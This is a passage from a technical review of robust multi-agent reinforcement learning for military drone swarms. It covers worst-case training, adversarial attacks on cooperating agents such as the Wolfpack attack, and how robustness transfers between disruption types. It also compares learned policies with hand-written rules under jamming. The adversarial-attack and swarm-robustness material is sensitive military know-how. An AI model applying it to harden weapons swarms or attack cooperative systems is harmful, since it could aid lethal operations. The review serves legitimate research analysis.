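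That benefit depends on the weaknesses being unrelated, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that altered inputs designed to disrupt one video-game policy also disrupted others trained for the same game. But in the vehicle experiment described earlier, altered messages designed on a substitute network barely affected the original. The cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another, ELF OpenGo. However, human players adapted the attack and beat both programs, along with several other leading ones.

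The Go programs shared this flaw even though different teams had built them, and changing the type of network didn't remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, the training method the programs had in common. Giving each group of drones a different network may therefore offer little protection if all the networks train against the same opponents in the same simulator.

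## How does worst-case training work, and what does it cost?

A policy trained against a few known opponents may fail against a new one. *Worst-case training*, or minimax training, instead aims to find the policy that does best under the most harmful disruption in an *uncertainty set*, which the designers choose in advance. The set can contain opponents, forces on the airframe, sensor errors, lost messages or harmful actions by a teammate.

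### The worst case and the average

If $J(\pi,u)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under disruption $u$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, worst-case training tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi,u)$$

*Domain randomization* draws disruptions at random during training and maximises the average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p}\left[J(\pi,u)\right]$$

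The designers also have to choose $p$, the probability of each disruption. Examples of training with random disruptions include message dropout and varied motor strength.

Suppose policy A scores 10 points in an undisturbed mission and 2 under jamming, while policy B scores 7 and 6. The worst result is 2 for A and 6 for B, so worst-case training favors B. If jamming occurs with probability $q$, A averages $10-8q$ and B averages $7-q$, so A has the higher average whenever $q$ is below 3/7, about 43 percent.

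This average treats $q$ as fixed, but an enemy decides when to jam. Suppose the enemy loses the equivalent of 3 points each time it jams, because jamming reveals the jammer's position. Jamming lowers A's score by 8 points, which is more than the enemy loses, but lowers B's by only 1. An enemy who knows which policy the swarm uses would therefore jam A but not B, so A would score 2 points and B would score 7.

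*Distributionally robust* training is an option between the two extremes. Its uncertainty set contains probabilities instead of individual disruptions, and the size of the set can determine which policy is safer. If the designers know only that $q$ is at most 0.3, the lowest possible average is 7.6 for A and 6.7 for B, so A is safer. If $q$ could be as high as 0.6, the lowest averages are 5.2 and 6.4, so B is safer.

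### Training a policy and an adversary in turns

A simulator can't try every disruption in a large set, so many methods train a second network, the *adversary*, to find harmful ones. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach on simulated robots. Their method, RARL, is the one that Dash and colleagues later compared with ARMOR. The adversary could push on selected parts of the robot, such as the feet of a walking machine. Training follows a loop:

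1. Both networks start with random behaviour.
2. The software holds the adversary fixed and trains the policy for several rounds to raise its reward.
3. It then holds the policy fixed and trains the adversary, whose reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed.
4. It returns to the second step and repeats the cycle.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a policy trained against a fixed adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. A trained adversary can find disturbances that a designer might miss. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole upright. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

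Pinto and colleagues chose forces because many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Unexpected friction, for example, is a force against the direction of motion. Their policies performed better than ordinary ones when the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction after training.

Taking turns doesn't guarantee that the two networks settle on a good solution. In the earlier example with two gates, the guard drone may learn to cover whichever gate the attacker used last. The attacker then learns to use the other gate, and the cycle repeats. The best strategy for the guard is to cover each gate half the time, but training may never reach it. The policy also trains only against disruptions that the adversary finds, so a poorly trained adversary makes the policy look more robust than it is.

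### From one robot to a team

In a team, the adversary can also control teammates. M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, trains each agent as if all the others were trying to harm it. Finding their most harmful actions would require a search at every training step, so M3DDPG approximates them. It calculates how a small change in each teammate's action would lower the critic's estimate, then moves the actions one step in that direction.

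A single step can miss the most dangerous action a teammate could take. Suppose a teammate's slight left turn harms a drone's performance slightly more than a slight right turn, but a hard right turn causes a collision. The calculation selects a left turn, so the drone never practises avoiding the collision.

*ROMAX* (2021) replaces this step with a calculated bound on the worst case. It compares the methods on two competitive tasks, with each method's policies playing both sides. ROMAX had the best combined scores, at −0.053 and −0.805. M3DDPG beat MADDPG in one task (−1.533 against −2.187) and did slightly worse in the other (−1.552 against −1.463).

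Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, assume that the adversary controls small errors in what each agent observes. Their method, ERNIE, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, $\delta$ is an error no larger than $\epsilon$, and $D$ measures the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the error. In *adversarial regularization*, an adversary searches for the error that changes the output most, and training then reduces that change. A second version of ERNIE limits how much the estimated value of the team's actions can change when a few agents act differently.

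Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE on traffic lights at four junctions, then changed the cars' speed, the amount of traffic and the road layout. Small changes sharply reduced the performance of ordinary policies but affected ERNIE's policies less. Policies trained with random noise coped with noisy observations but did poorly when the cars' speed changed. Over ten training runs, the best policies from each method performed equally well, and ERNIE's advantage came from producing fewer bad ones.

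### Many attackers, or none

ROMANCE, a 2023 method, lets the adversary replace agents' actions a limited number of times per episode. Each attack replaces one agent's action with the action that agent estimates to be worst. ROMANCE evolves a varied group of these attackers so that the team doesn't specialise against one (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

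Training against more attackers doesn't always make a policy more robust. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), single simulated robots learned more robust policies when trained against only the few most harmful attackers in a group than when training averaged over the whole group. The weak attackers presumably diluted the effect of the strong ones.

If any combination of drones could be compromised, a team of $N$ drones has $2^N-1$ cases to prepare for, which is 1,023 for ten drones and more than a million for twenty. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that methods which train on these cases separately can't explore each one well enough, while methods like M3DDPG, which treat every other agent as hostile, produce policies that are too pessimistic.

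The paper's alternative, MIR3, trains without an adversary. It replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t-\lambda\, I(h_t;a_t)$$

where $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the *mutual information* between what the agents have observed so far and what they do. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a teammate turns left or right equally often and a drone always copies it, their turns share one bit of information. If the drone ignores the teammate, they share none. The penalty therefore discourages agents from reacting to one another unless the reaction earns enough reward.

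The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, has to be chosen carefully. In a StarCraft battle, values up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its performance without an attack. With larger values, the agents stopped using their observations and performed badly with or without an attack.

The researchers also tested MIR3 on the task described earlier, in which ten wheeled robots have to gather in one place despite an adversary. Its average reward was 14 percent higher than the best alternative's. Some robots trained with the other methods followed the adversary, while those trained with MIR3 stayed together. The researchers acknowledge that direct worst-case training may work better when only a few threats are possible, because it can then cover each one thoroughly.

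### Attacking the agents that come to help

Teammates can learn to cover for a single agent under attack. The Wolfpack attack exploits this by first replacing the action of one randomly chosen agent, then attacking the teammates whose behaviour is likely to change most in response. A network that predicts the next steps of the battle helps choose when this sequence will do the most damage. The attack also uses the team's value estimates, so it assumes access to the team's networks.

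In a StarCraft battle with eight identical units, the attack disrupted one unit for one step and then three others for three steps. The disruption reduced the win rate of an ordinary QMIX team from 97.6 to 11.4 percent. Lee and colleagues then trained teams under the attack, a method they call WALL. The table shows average win rates, in percent, across six battles. RAP is a version of RARL that picks its attackers at random from a group.

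| Training method | No attack | Random actions | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL had the highest average in every column, but it was the only method trained against the Wolfpack attack. Among the other methods, training with random actions protected best against that attack, ahead of all four methods that use an adversary. An adversary can make training more efficient, but it can also concentrate practice on the wrong attacks.

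Some randomness also helped WALL. Policies were less robust when Lee and colleagues chose the first victim to do the most damage instead of at random, and when the attack concentrated too heavily on a few critical moments. In both cases, the most harmful attacks gave the team less varied practice.

### How large should the uncertainty set be?

Designers have to choose both the contents and the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose they expect jamming to block 20 of the 100 messages in a mission. If the simulator drops each message independently with probability 0.2, training will almost never include a long blackout. An adversary that can block any 20 messages can block 20 in a row at the worst possible moment, but it can also choose from about $5\times10^{20}$ other patterns, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

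Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, control the size of the set with a single number, $\rho$. They adapted QMIX and two related methods, including VDN, which simply adds up the agents' value estimates. In one version, the environment follows the simulator with probability $1-\rho$ at each step and can do anything with probability $\rho$. The worst possibility is a state with no further reward, so training aims for the value

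$$Q(h,a)=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\right]$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return when the team takes joint action $a$ after the observations and actions in $h$, and $h'$ is the history one step later.

Calculating a separate worst case for each agent can break their coordination. Suppose two drones must stay together and can fly north or south, with one interceptor guarding one of the routes. If drone A prepares for an interceptor in the north and drone B for one in the south, A flies south and B flies north. Qu and colleagues avoid this by calculating one worst case for the whole team and basing every agent's estimates on it.

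The method was tested in a StarCraft battle of three units against five. The policies were trained with accurate enemy positions, then tested with random errors in those positions. A small $\rho$ significantly improved the win rate under these errors. As $\rho$ increased, the benefit grew and then shrank, and large values made the policies too cautious.

A large $\rho$ may do harm partly because, in the equation, it has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 50 steps away normally counts for 61 percent of an immediate one. At $\rho=0.01$ it counts for 37 percent, and at $\rho=0.1$ for 0.3 percent. Taking a risk now to win later then adds little to the return that training maximizes.

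The researchers also tested policies that control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. Here they used a second type of uncertainty set, which limits the total change in probabilities. Their methods scored 9 to 43 percent higher than the ordinary versions when both the climate and the season differed from training. They chose $\rho$ by trying different values in two buildings with other climates. Designers of a drone swarm could choose it this way only if they had realistic examples of the jamming they expected, and measurements of jammed links are scarce.

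### What do the guarantees require?

In theory, the contest between a policy and its adversary has a balance point where neither can improve by changing its behaviour. The policy's return at that point is the highest that any policy can guarantee. Computing the point exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, so Pinto and colleagues approximate it by training the policy and the adversary in turns. Neural networks trained this way may not reach the balance point.

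The problem is simpler when the attacker is fixed, because the attacker becomes part of the environment and the usual results about finding a best policy apply. The convergence guarantee for ROMANCE and WALL relies on this, so it covers only that attacker, and an enemy can change tactics.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from false observations. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each error is no larger than $\epsilon$, the expected return changes by at most

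$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its observations. The proof doesn't assume that the environment itself changes smoothly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is $20{,}000\,L\epsilon$, but the return can't change by more than 200 in any case. The guarantee is therefore useful only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01, which means that the largest error hardly changes the policy's choices at all. It supports the general idea that smoother policies are safer but says little about large false positions from GPS spoofing.

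The guarantee from Qu and colleagues covers changes in the environment. If the real environment lies within the uncertainty set, the value achievable in use is at least the value calculated in training. The theory also assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, and that the training method can represent the values correctly.

The StarCraft test doesn't meet these conditions. The uncertainty set requires the simulator's normal outcome to occur with probability at least $1-\rho$, but the random errors changed nearly every observation of the enemy and hid its true position. The improvement in that test is therefore an experimental result that the guarantee doesn't explain.

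Another common assumption is *rectangularity*, which lets the worst case change independently for every situation and action. It makes the calculation manageable but can exaggerate the threat. For example, the worst case could place a jammer north of the swarm at one step and south of it at the next, although a real jammer can't move that fast. The policy may then perform worse because it was trained against threats that can't occur.

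Rectangularity is realistic for some attackers. Sun and Wang prove that, in their model of a centrally controlled team, it exactly describes compromised drones that learn the plan before each step and can attack as often as they like. If the drones could attack only a few times, each attack would leave fewer for later, and treating each step separately would overstate the danger.

### Performance, stability and computing time

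Worst-case training doesn't always reduce performance in normal conditions. In the six StarCraft battles, RARL lowered the average undisturbed win rate from 98.7 to 92.5 percent, while ERNIE and WALL didn't measurably lower it. Pinto and colleagues compared the best policies from RARL and ordinary training on five simulated robots. Without disturbances, RARL's policy scored 7 and 8 percent higher on two robots, the same on one and about 1 percent lower on the other two.

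How much robust training reduces undisturbed performance depends partly on whether the task has several good solutions. In the example with policies A and B, robustness lowers the undisturbed score by 3 points because no policy earns 10 undisturbed and 6 under jamming. If such a policy existed, there would be no loss. Qu and colleagues found that robust training sometimes improved performance even in the training environment. They suggest that it compensates for errors that occur because each agent has incomplete information and acts separately.

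The StarCraft results may also understate how much worst-case training reduces performance. Ordinary teams already won nearly every battle, so a robust team could fight less efficiently and still win. The reduction was clear in the battle with neutral agents described earlier, where retraining against the attack made the team much worse in undisturbed battles.

Unstable training can be a more serious problem than a small drop in average performance, because a developer who trains only one policy could get a bad one. In one of the six StarCraft battles, RARL's undisturbed win rate averaged 84.0 percent over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. Four runs near 99 percent and one near 24 percent would produce almost exactly these figures.

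*Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes RARL's instability to an adversary that can learn faster than the policy. The disturbances become too strong before the policy has learned to handle weaker ones, and if it fails whatever it does, its rewards give it little guidance. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this:

- *Taming the Adversary* judges the policy by the damage it suffers relative to the strength of the disturbance, so stronger disturbances don't automatically count as better attacks.
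- ERNIE calculates how the adversary's choice will change as the policy changes, and includes this in each update.
- WALL limits how many agents the adversary can attack. In the eight-unit battle, attacking three helpers worked best, while attacking four made learning worse.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead make attacks more frequent only once the team succeeds often enough. They trained StarCraft teams under a new attack that splits each team into two groups and disrupts cooperation between them. In a battle with one unit missing, teams trained with this gradual increase won more often than teams trained with attacks at a fixed rate.

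Adversaries also take computing time, because the software has to calculate or train an attack as well as the policy. The mutual information study measured the average training time per epoch (one round of training), in seconds:

| Method | StarCraft, four units against three | Ten robots that gather in one place |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, no robust training | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 1.57 |
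| M3DDPG | 0.41 | 2.16 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | 2.82 |

The StarCraft training times varied too much for the smaller differences to mean much. With ten robots, the three methods that calculate attacks took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long as ordinary training, while MIR3 took only 3 percent longer. Drones don't need the adversary to run the finished policy, so they do no extra computation after deployment.

### When the real threat is outside the set

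A policy can do well against every disruption in its uncertainty set and still fail against one that the designers left out. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested this with ARMOR, a simulated drone policy trained to withstand false sensor readings. The attacker instead changed one of the policy's four flight commands before it reached the motors. ARMOR completed 50 percent of missions and crashed in 36 percent, while a policy without robust training completed 40 percent and crashed in 47 percent. When the attacker changed all four commands, both policies failed every mission.

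ASGARD adds a small network between the policy and the motors to correct altered commands. It completed 95 percent of missions when one command was false and 67 percent when all four were. The attacker altered commands after the policy had chosen them, so the policy alone couldn't have corrected them at the moment of attack. The designers had to change the control system as well as the training.

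Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in their StarCraft tests. WALL had resisted the Wolfpack attack, but its win rate fell sharply under their new attack, which hides two groups of units from each other and makes some units act in ways that barely influence the other group. Most of the robust methods also did much worse when one or two units were missing, although attrition is among the most predictable threats to a military swarm.

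Designers can add a missing threat to the set used in training once they know about it, but each addition gives the training adversary more to search and may make the policy more cautious. A real enemy still needs only one effective disruption that the set leaves out.

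## Does robustness to one kind of disruption carry over to others?

Designers can't train a policy against every disruption, so they need to know whether resistance to one kind brings resistance to others. The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues at Beihang University and partner institutions, whose formulas for robustness and resilience appear in the first section.

### The 82,620 experiments

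The group used 18 simulated tasks. In six of them, quadrotors fly to shared or separate goals, avoid obstacles, swap places or pass through another group. Six tasks involve a pair of robotic hands, three involve traffic control and three involve voltage control in power grids. The group trained policies without disruptions, using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. They then tested the finished policies under 13 disruptions:

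| What changes | Forms of disruption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random errors, errors calculated to change the next action most, or errors chosen by a trained adversary, each applied to all agents or one | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, actions that look worst at that moment, or actions chosen by a trained adversary, each applied to all agents or one | 6 |
| Environment | 50 random variations of the simulator's settings, of which only the worst result counts | 1 |

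Disruptions to a single agent were generally twice as strong as those to all agents.

Five training runs for each combination of 18 tasks and 34 variants of the training settings gives about 3,000 policies. Each policy went through 27 tests: one without disruption, 13 during disruptions and 13 after they had ended. That makes 82,620 tests in total. The work took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics cards.

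### Does a good undisturbed score predict robustness?

Policies that scored well without disruption also tended to score well under mild disruption, but this link weakened almost linearly as disruptions became more damaging. The correlation between how damaging a disruption was and how much the link weakened was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

A likely reason is that mild disruption leaves a policy in situations close to those it trained on. Severe disruption puts it in unfamiliar situations, where two policies with equal undisturbed scores may behave quite differently. Undisturbed scores are therefore less useful for choosing a policy that must handle heavy interference.

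None of the three algorithms was significantly more robust overall. MADDPG was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. The actions of the other two become more predictable as training goes on.

### False observations and altered actions

Robustness to false observations was a poor predictor of robustness to altered actions or a changed environment. The group compared scores under every pair of disruptions and found significantly lower correlations between these categories than within them. They call the categories "uncorrelated", but the statistical test shows only that the correlations between them are lower.

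A simple controller shows how the two kinds of robustness can conflict. Suppose a drone holds its position by correcting a fixed share of its estimated drift at each step. Either altered commands push it 0.2 metres per step in one direction, or its position readings contain random errors, typically of 1 metre.

| Share corrected per step | Steady displacement from the push | Typical displacement from false readings |
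|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 m | 0.33 m |
| 80% | 0.25 m | 0.82 m |

Strong corrections counter the push but also make the drone follow its false readings.

ARMOR, the drone policy described earlier, fits this pattern. Training with one kind of false sensor reading helped it against another but gave it little protection when an attacker altered its flight commands.

Li and colleagues also report that a team that copes with small errors in every agent may not cope with a large error in one. A team may handle small errors by keeping slightly wider gaps, but if one drone makes a large error, its teammates must stop relying on it. They suggest this explains why M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for small changes in all the others' actions, fails when one agent behaves very differently.

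The statistical evidence for this second result is weaker. Twelve disruptions form 66 pairs, but the reported test has 144 data points, so it appears to count pairs more than once. Correcting for this would roughly halve the test statistic and leave the result doubtful. The test that compares observations, actions and the environment seems to have the same problem, but its result is strong enough to hold after the correction.

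Research on single agents suggests the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms in a simple grid world and reviewed published benchmarks. The ranking of methods depended on which part of the task changed, and no method was best in every case.

The way a team combines messages can also protect against one disruption and worsen another. In a test by Bansal and Gangwani, four agents pooled their object detections on a grid, keeping the highest value reported for each square. A lost message adds nothing to this map, but a false detection always stays in it. Detection accuracy stayed at 95.8 out of 100 when messages were lost or late, and fell to 14.0 when their content was wrong or badly out of date. Agents that never communicated also scored 95.8, so the test is weak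 evidence that this way of pooling protects against lost messages.

### Training settings can matter more than the algorithm

Before training, designers choose settings such as the network's size and the *learning rate*, which controls how much each update changes the network. Li and colleagues varied 15 of these settings, one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting affected performance more than switching to another algorithm.

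The group then looked for the best combination of settings for each task. On average, these settings raised undisturbed performance by 52.60 percent, robustness by 34.78 percent and resilience by 60.34 percent. The same settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, the method that trains policies to react less to small errors, by 65.83 percent.

The study expresses each setting's effect as a percentage of the default policy's lead over an untrained network. If an untrained network scores 20 points and the default policy scores 40, a 35 percent gain means a score of 47 rather than 54. The group also chose the best settings using the same measures on which it reports the gains. Because robustness carries over poorly between categories, the improvement against an unfamiliar disruption could be much smaller.

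One useful setting was *early stopping*, which here means keeping the version of a policy with the best combined score instead of the last version. On average, it raised robustness by 13.62 percent, but undisturbed performance and resilience by less than 3 percent. Robustness can keep changing after the undisturbed score levels off, so developers have to test it during training.

Letting the critic learn faster than the actor also helped, both alone and in combination with other settings. Two other recommended changes helped on their own: using Leaky ReLU, a variation on the function inside each artificial neuron, and switching off GAE, a common way to estimate how much better an action turned out than expected. But both had negative weights in an appendix analysis of combined settings, so developers can't assume that improvements found separately will add up.

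### Should every drone run the same network?

Many swarms use *parameter sharing*, in which every agent runs the same network. This speeds up learning because all agents' experience trains one policy. Across the 18 tasks, however, sharing reduced average robustness, resilience and performance without disturbances.

A shared network makes it harder for drones to learn different roles. Suppose four drones must each take a different target out of four, and all receive identical inputs. A shared policy gives every drone the same probabilities, so its best option is to choose each target with equal probability. The drones then pick four different targets only about 9 percent of the time ($4!/4^4$). Separate networks could learn a fixed assignment that always works, and so could a shared network that receives each drone's number as an input.

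Sharing one policy among agents may also make a team easier to disrupt. According to Li and colleagues, a shared policy assumes that all agents behave alike, so it is more vulnerable when a disruption changes some of them.

They checked the effect on undisturbed performance in other common test environments. The table shows average returns with MAPPO over five training runs. In the last two tasks, each agent controls some of the joints of a single robot.

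| Task | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three identical units | 18.62 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, five units of two types | 28.74 | 25.21 |
| Agents that spread out over landmarks | −27.56 | −27.25 |
| Four-legged robot, four agents | 12,256 | 17,261 |
| Two-legged running robot, six agents | 19,273 | 28,280 |

The paper recommends sharing for agents with similar observations and goals, but it is inconsistent about which tasks qualify. The main text gives traffic control as an example of agents that need different strategies, while the appendix reports that sharing consistently helped there because the agents are alike. The appendix also lists quadrotors as a case where sharing was less effective, although the aircraft are identical. Their separate goals may explain this, but the paper doesn't test that.

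### What the study leaves out

The environmental disruption for quadrotors is a weak test of flight conditions because none of the nine settings it varies represents wind, extra weight or a weak motor. Four settings describe collisions and obstacles, three set penalties in the reward, and the other two set the length of the flight and how often training reuses past experience. Changing a penalty alters a finished policy's score but not how it flies.

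The study also didn't test lost messages, jamming, destroyed agents or several disruptions at once. Its false observations change values without removing any, and agents with altered actions remain in the team. Of the threats in earlier sections, these disruptions most closely resemble a drone with a spoofed position and a compromised drone that moves wrongly.

### When disruptions combine

One jammer can block radio messages and satellite navigation at the same time, while other weapons destroy drones. Suppose a swarm completes all of its missions in normal conditions, 80 percent without radio and 70 percent without satellite navigation. If the two reductions add, it completes 50 percent when both fail. If each failure independently has a chance of ruining a mission, it completes 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7).

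Disruptions in combination could do much more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If the drones can find their positions either from satellites or from radio measurements between them, a test that removes one source leaves the other as a backup, while a combined test removes both. The combined harm can also be less than the sum, because once jamming has blocked every message, delay can do no further harm.

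The clearest measurements come from a single simulated robot. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) trained a two-legged walker in normal conditions, then hid some of its sensor readings, changed its physical behaviour, or did both. The physical changes included a motor delay and a heavier body. In one case, hiding readings reduced performance by 19 percent and the physical change reduced it by 27 percent. Together they reduced it by 77 percent, whereas the loss would have been 46 percent if the two effects had added and 41 percent if they had been independent.

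The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5 percent of normal performance in about 13 percent of 120 configurations. The share was about 23 percent when the motors responded late and 9 percent when they didn't. These shares depend on how strong the researchers made the disruptions, because combining two disruptions that each remove most of the performance can't add much further loss.

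Banerjee and Goan attribute the effect to the robot's inability to tell what has gone wrong. If it ends up in an unexpected place, its position estimate may be wrong or its mechanics may have changed, and it needs to know one to determine the other. A drone faces a similar problem when it must tell a jammed teammate from a destroyed one.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, includes more extreme cases. Policies that succeeded 69.6 to 99.2 percent of the time under single disturbances succeeded only 9.2 to 12.9 percent of the time under three combinations of them. According to the paper, a success rate below that of the worst single disturbance doesn't prove that the disturbances interact, because independent failures also accumulate. But if the failures had been independent, the policies would have succeeded at least 48 percent of the time under two disturbances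 and 34 percent under three. The paper highlights these combinations as its key evidence, so their effect isn't typical.

Few experiments with several robots allow this comparison. Lourenço and Grilo observe that most research treats jamming, route planning and swarm coordination separately. Studies that do combine disruptions often change them together or vary only one:

- In *EgoSwarm* (2026), a learned policy for robot teams faced 30 percent message loss and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds together. Average success fell from 72.2 to 66.7 percent, which is encouraging, but without separate results for loss and delay it doesn't show how they interact.
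- *UC-PSRO* exposes 25 simulated drones to broken links, jammers and lethal defenders, but its robustness test varies only the share of broken links.
- *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) combines false relative positions with radio noise in a swarm that doesn't use learned policies. One test varies how often the positions are false but keeps the noise constant.
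- Horaira's hardest test of hand-written swarm rules combines a short radio range, 50 percent message loss, three times the usual motor noise and an incomplete map.

Bansal and Gangwani briefly tested message loss together with reduced radio capacity. With no capacity, the agents reached 3.6 percent of their waypoints at every loss rate, the same as without communication. With half the capacity, message loss lowered performance further.

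Their results also show that a remedy for one disruption can fail under another. With 40 percent message loss, sending every message twice raised the share of waypoints reached from 55.0 to 86.1 percent. When both copies had to fit into the capacity normally used for one copy, the share fell to 31.9 percent because the software cut off half of each message. Compressing the messages could probably have prevented this, since messages an eighth of the size worked just as well on a perfect link.

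A design that removes a dependence may protect against several disruptions. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of several drones carrying a shared load fails in flight. Policies that ignored the other drones' states compensated for the failure and kept control, while policies that used this information began to swing the load strongly. Losing the radio messages that carry those states shouldn't affect the policies that ignore them either. Ignoring the other drones is easier when they share a load, because each can respond to its motion, than when a swarm has to divide up targets over a wide area.

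## Are learned policies more brittle than hand-written rules?

A drone that needs its teammates' messages can fail without them, whether it follows hand-written rules or a learned policy. A drop in a learned policy's performance under jamming is therefore not evidence that learned policies are more brittle. A fair comparison tests both controllers with the same task, information and disruption. The hand-written rules must also be carefully designed, because poor rules make a learned policy look better by comparison.

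A comparison of learned policies and hand-written rules should cover performance with and without the disruption. Suppose a learned policy completes 95 percent of missions normally and 70 percent under jamming, while hand-written rules complete 60 and 55 percent. The learned policy is more brittle because its completion rate falls further, but it is still the better choice under jamming.

### Twenty-five drones against six defenders

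Phillip Jiang's *UC-PSRO*, from August 2026, directly compares rules and learned policies under communication loss. In the simulation, 25 drones must reach a target defended by three fixed air defence sites and three interceptors, while two jammers block all links near them. A mission succeeds if at least 30 percent of the original drones (eight of the 25) are alive and close to the target at the same time. Each drone has the target's location and gets messages, which teammates can relay, about other drones' positions and the threats they have detected. The test also randomly cuts links that the jammers don't block.

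The hand-written rules pull each drone towards the target and push it away from threats and nearby teammates. Jiang compared them with four learned controllers, all based on MAPPO:

- Plain MAPPO trained without random cuts.
- MAPPO with a *dropout curriculum* trained with a growing share of links cut.
- MAPPO with changing objectives received new weights for progress, survival and other goals in every episode, so that a commander could later change the priorities without retraining.
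- The full method combined the curriculum, changing objectives and self-play.

The table shows the percentage of missions that succeeded, averaged over five training runs. The number after each slash comes from a repeat of the experiment that used different random seeds and didn't include the hand-written rules.

| Controller | No random cuts | 25% of links cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
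| Hand-written rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain MAPPO | 27 / 36 | 23 / 34 | 28 / 36 | 35 / 44 |
| MAPPO with dropout curriculum | 35 / 71 | 40 / 71 | 50 / 79 | 62 / 89 |
| MAPPO with changing objectives | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Full method | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The rules performed far better, but these figures don't show that the learned policies were more brittle. Plain MAPPO failed in most missions even without random link cuts, and cutting 75 percent of the links didn't make it worse. It had never learned the task well. It trained for at most 960,000 simulated time steps, compared with 500 million for Choi and colleagues' policy.

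The task also suits simple rules, because flying towards a known target usually works. The learned policies had to learn this from training, and at first none did. Their inputs didn't include the target's relative position, and the reward penalised drones for entering the defenders' detection range, so the drones learned to stay away. Jiang added the target's position to the inputs, limited the penalty to the range at which defenders can shoot, and rewarded drones for being near the target. He also lowered the share of drones that had to arrive together from 50 to 30 percent.

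Jiang suggests that the rules trade heavier losses for mission success, but the difference in losses is small. Between 84 and 87 percent of drones survived under the rules, compared with 86 to 88 percent under MAPPO with the dropout curriculum. The full method had similar survival rates but almost never completed the mission.

### Why did success rise as links failed?

Jiang's tentative explanation is that practice with failing links makes drones more self-reliant, so each flies to the target more decisively. He proposes testing this by measuring the spread in the drones' arrival times at different dropout rates.

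The training schedule suggests another explanation. The share of links cut rose from zero to 60 percent over the first 200 updates and stayed there for the other 400, and the policy receives the current dropout rate as an input. By the end of training, perfect communication may therefore have become unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues' pursuers, which had trained with delays, similarly did worse when messages arrived on time. Leaving all links intact but setting the dropout input to 60 percent would help test this explanation. If success rose, the input would be at least partly responsible.

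This can't explain why plain MAPPO also did slightly better at 75 percent dropout, since its training included no random cuts. Drones with fewer links receive information about fewer threats, which may give them less reason to turn away from the target. The improvement could also be due to chance. Across the two experiments, these two controllers' results had standard deviations of 15 to 43 percentage points between training runs, and changing only the random seeds moved the curriculum's success rate without cuts from 35 to 71 percent. The curriculum's rise with dropout is more convincing because it was 27 points in the first experiment and 18 in the repeat, compared with 8 points each time for plain MAPPO.

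Even at a dropout rate of 75 percent, a drone with ten teammates in range loses all ten links in the same step only about 6 percent of the time ($0.75^{10}$), and a single remaining link can connect it to the rest of the group. The test therefore gives little indication of how the policies would handle a long blackout.

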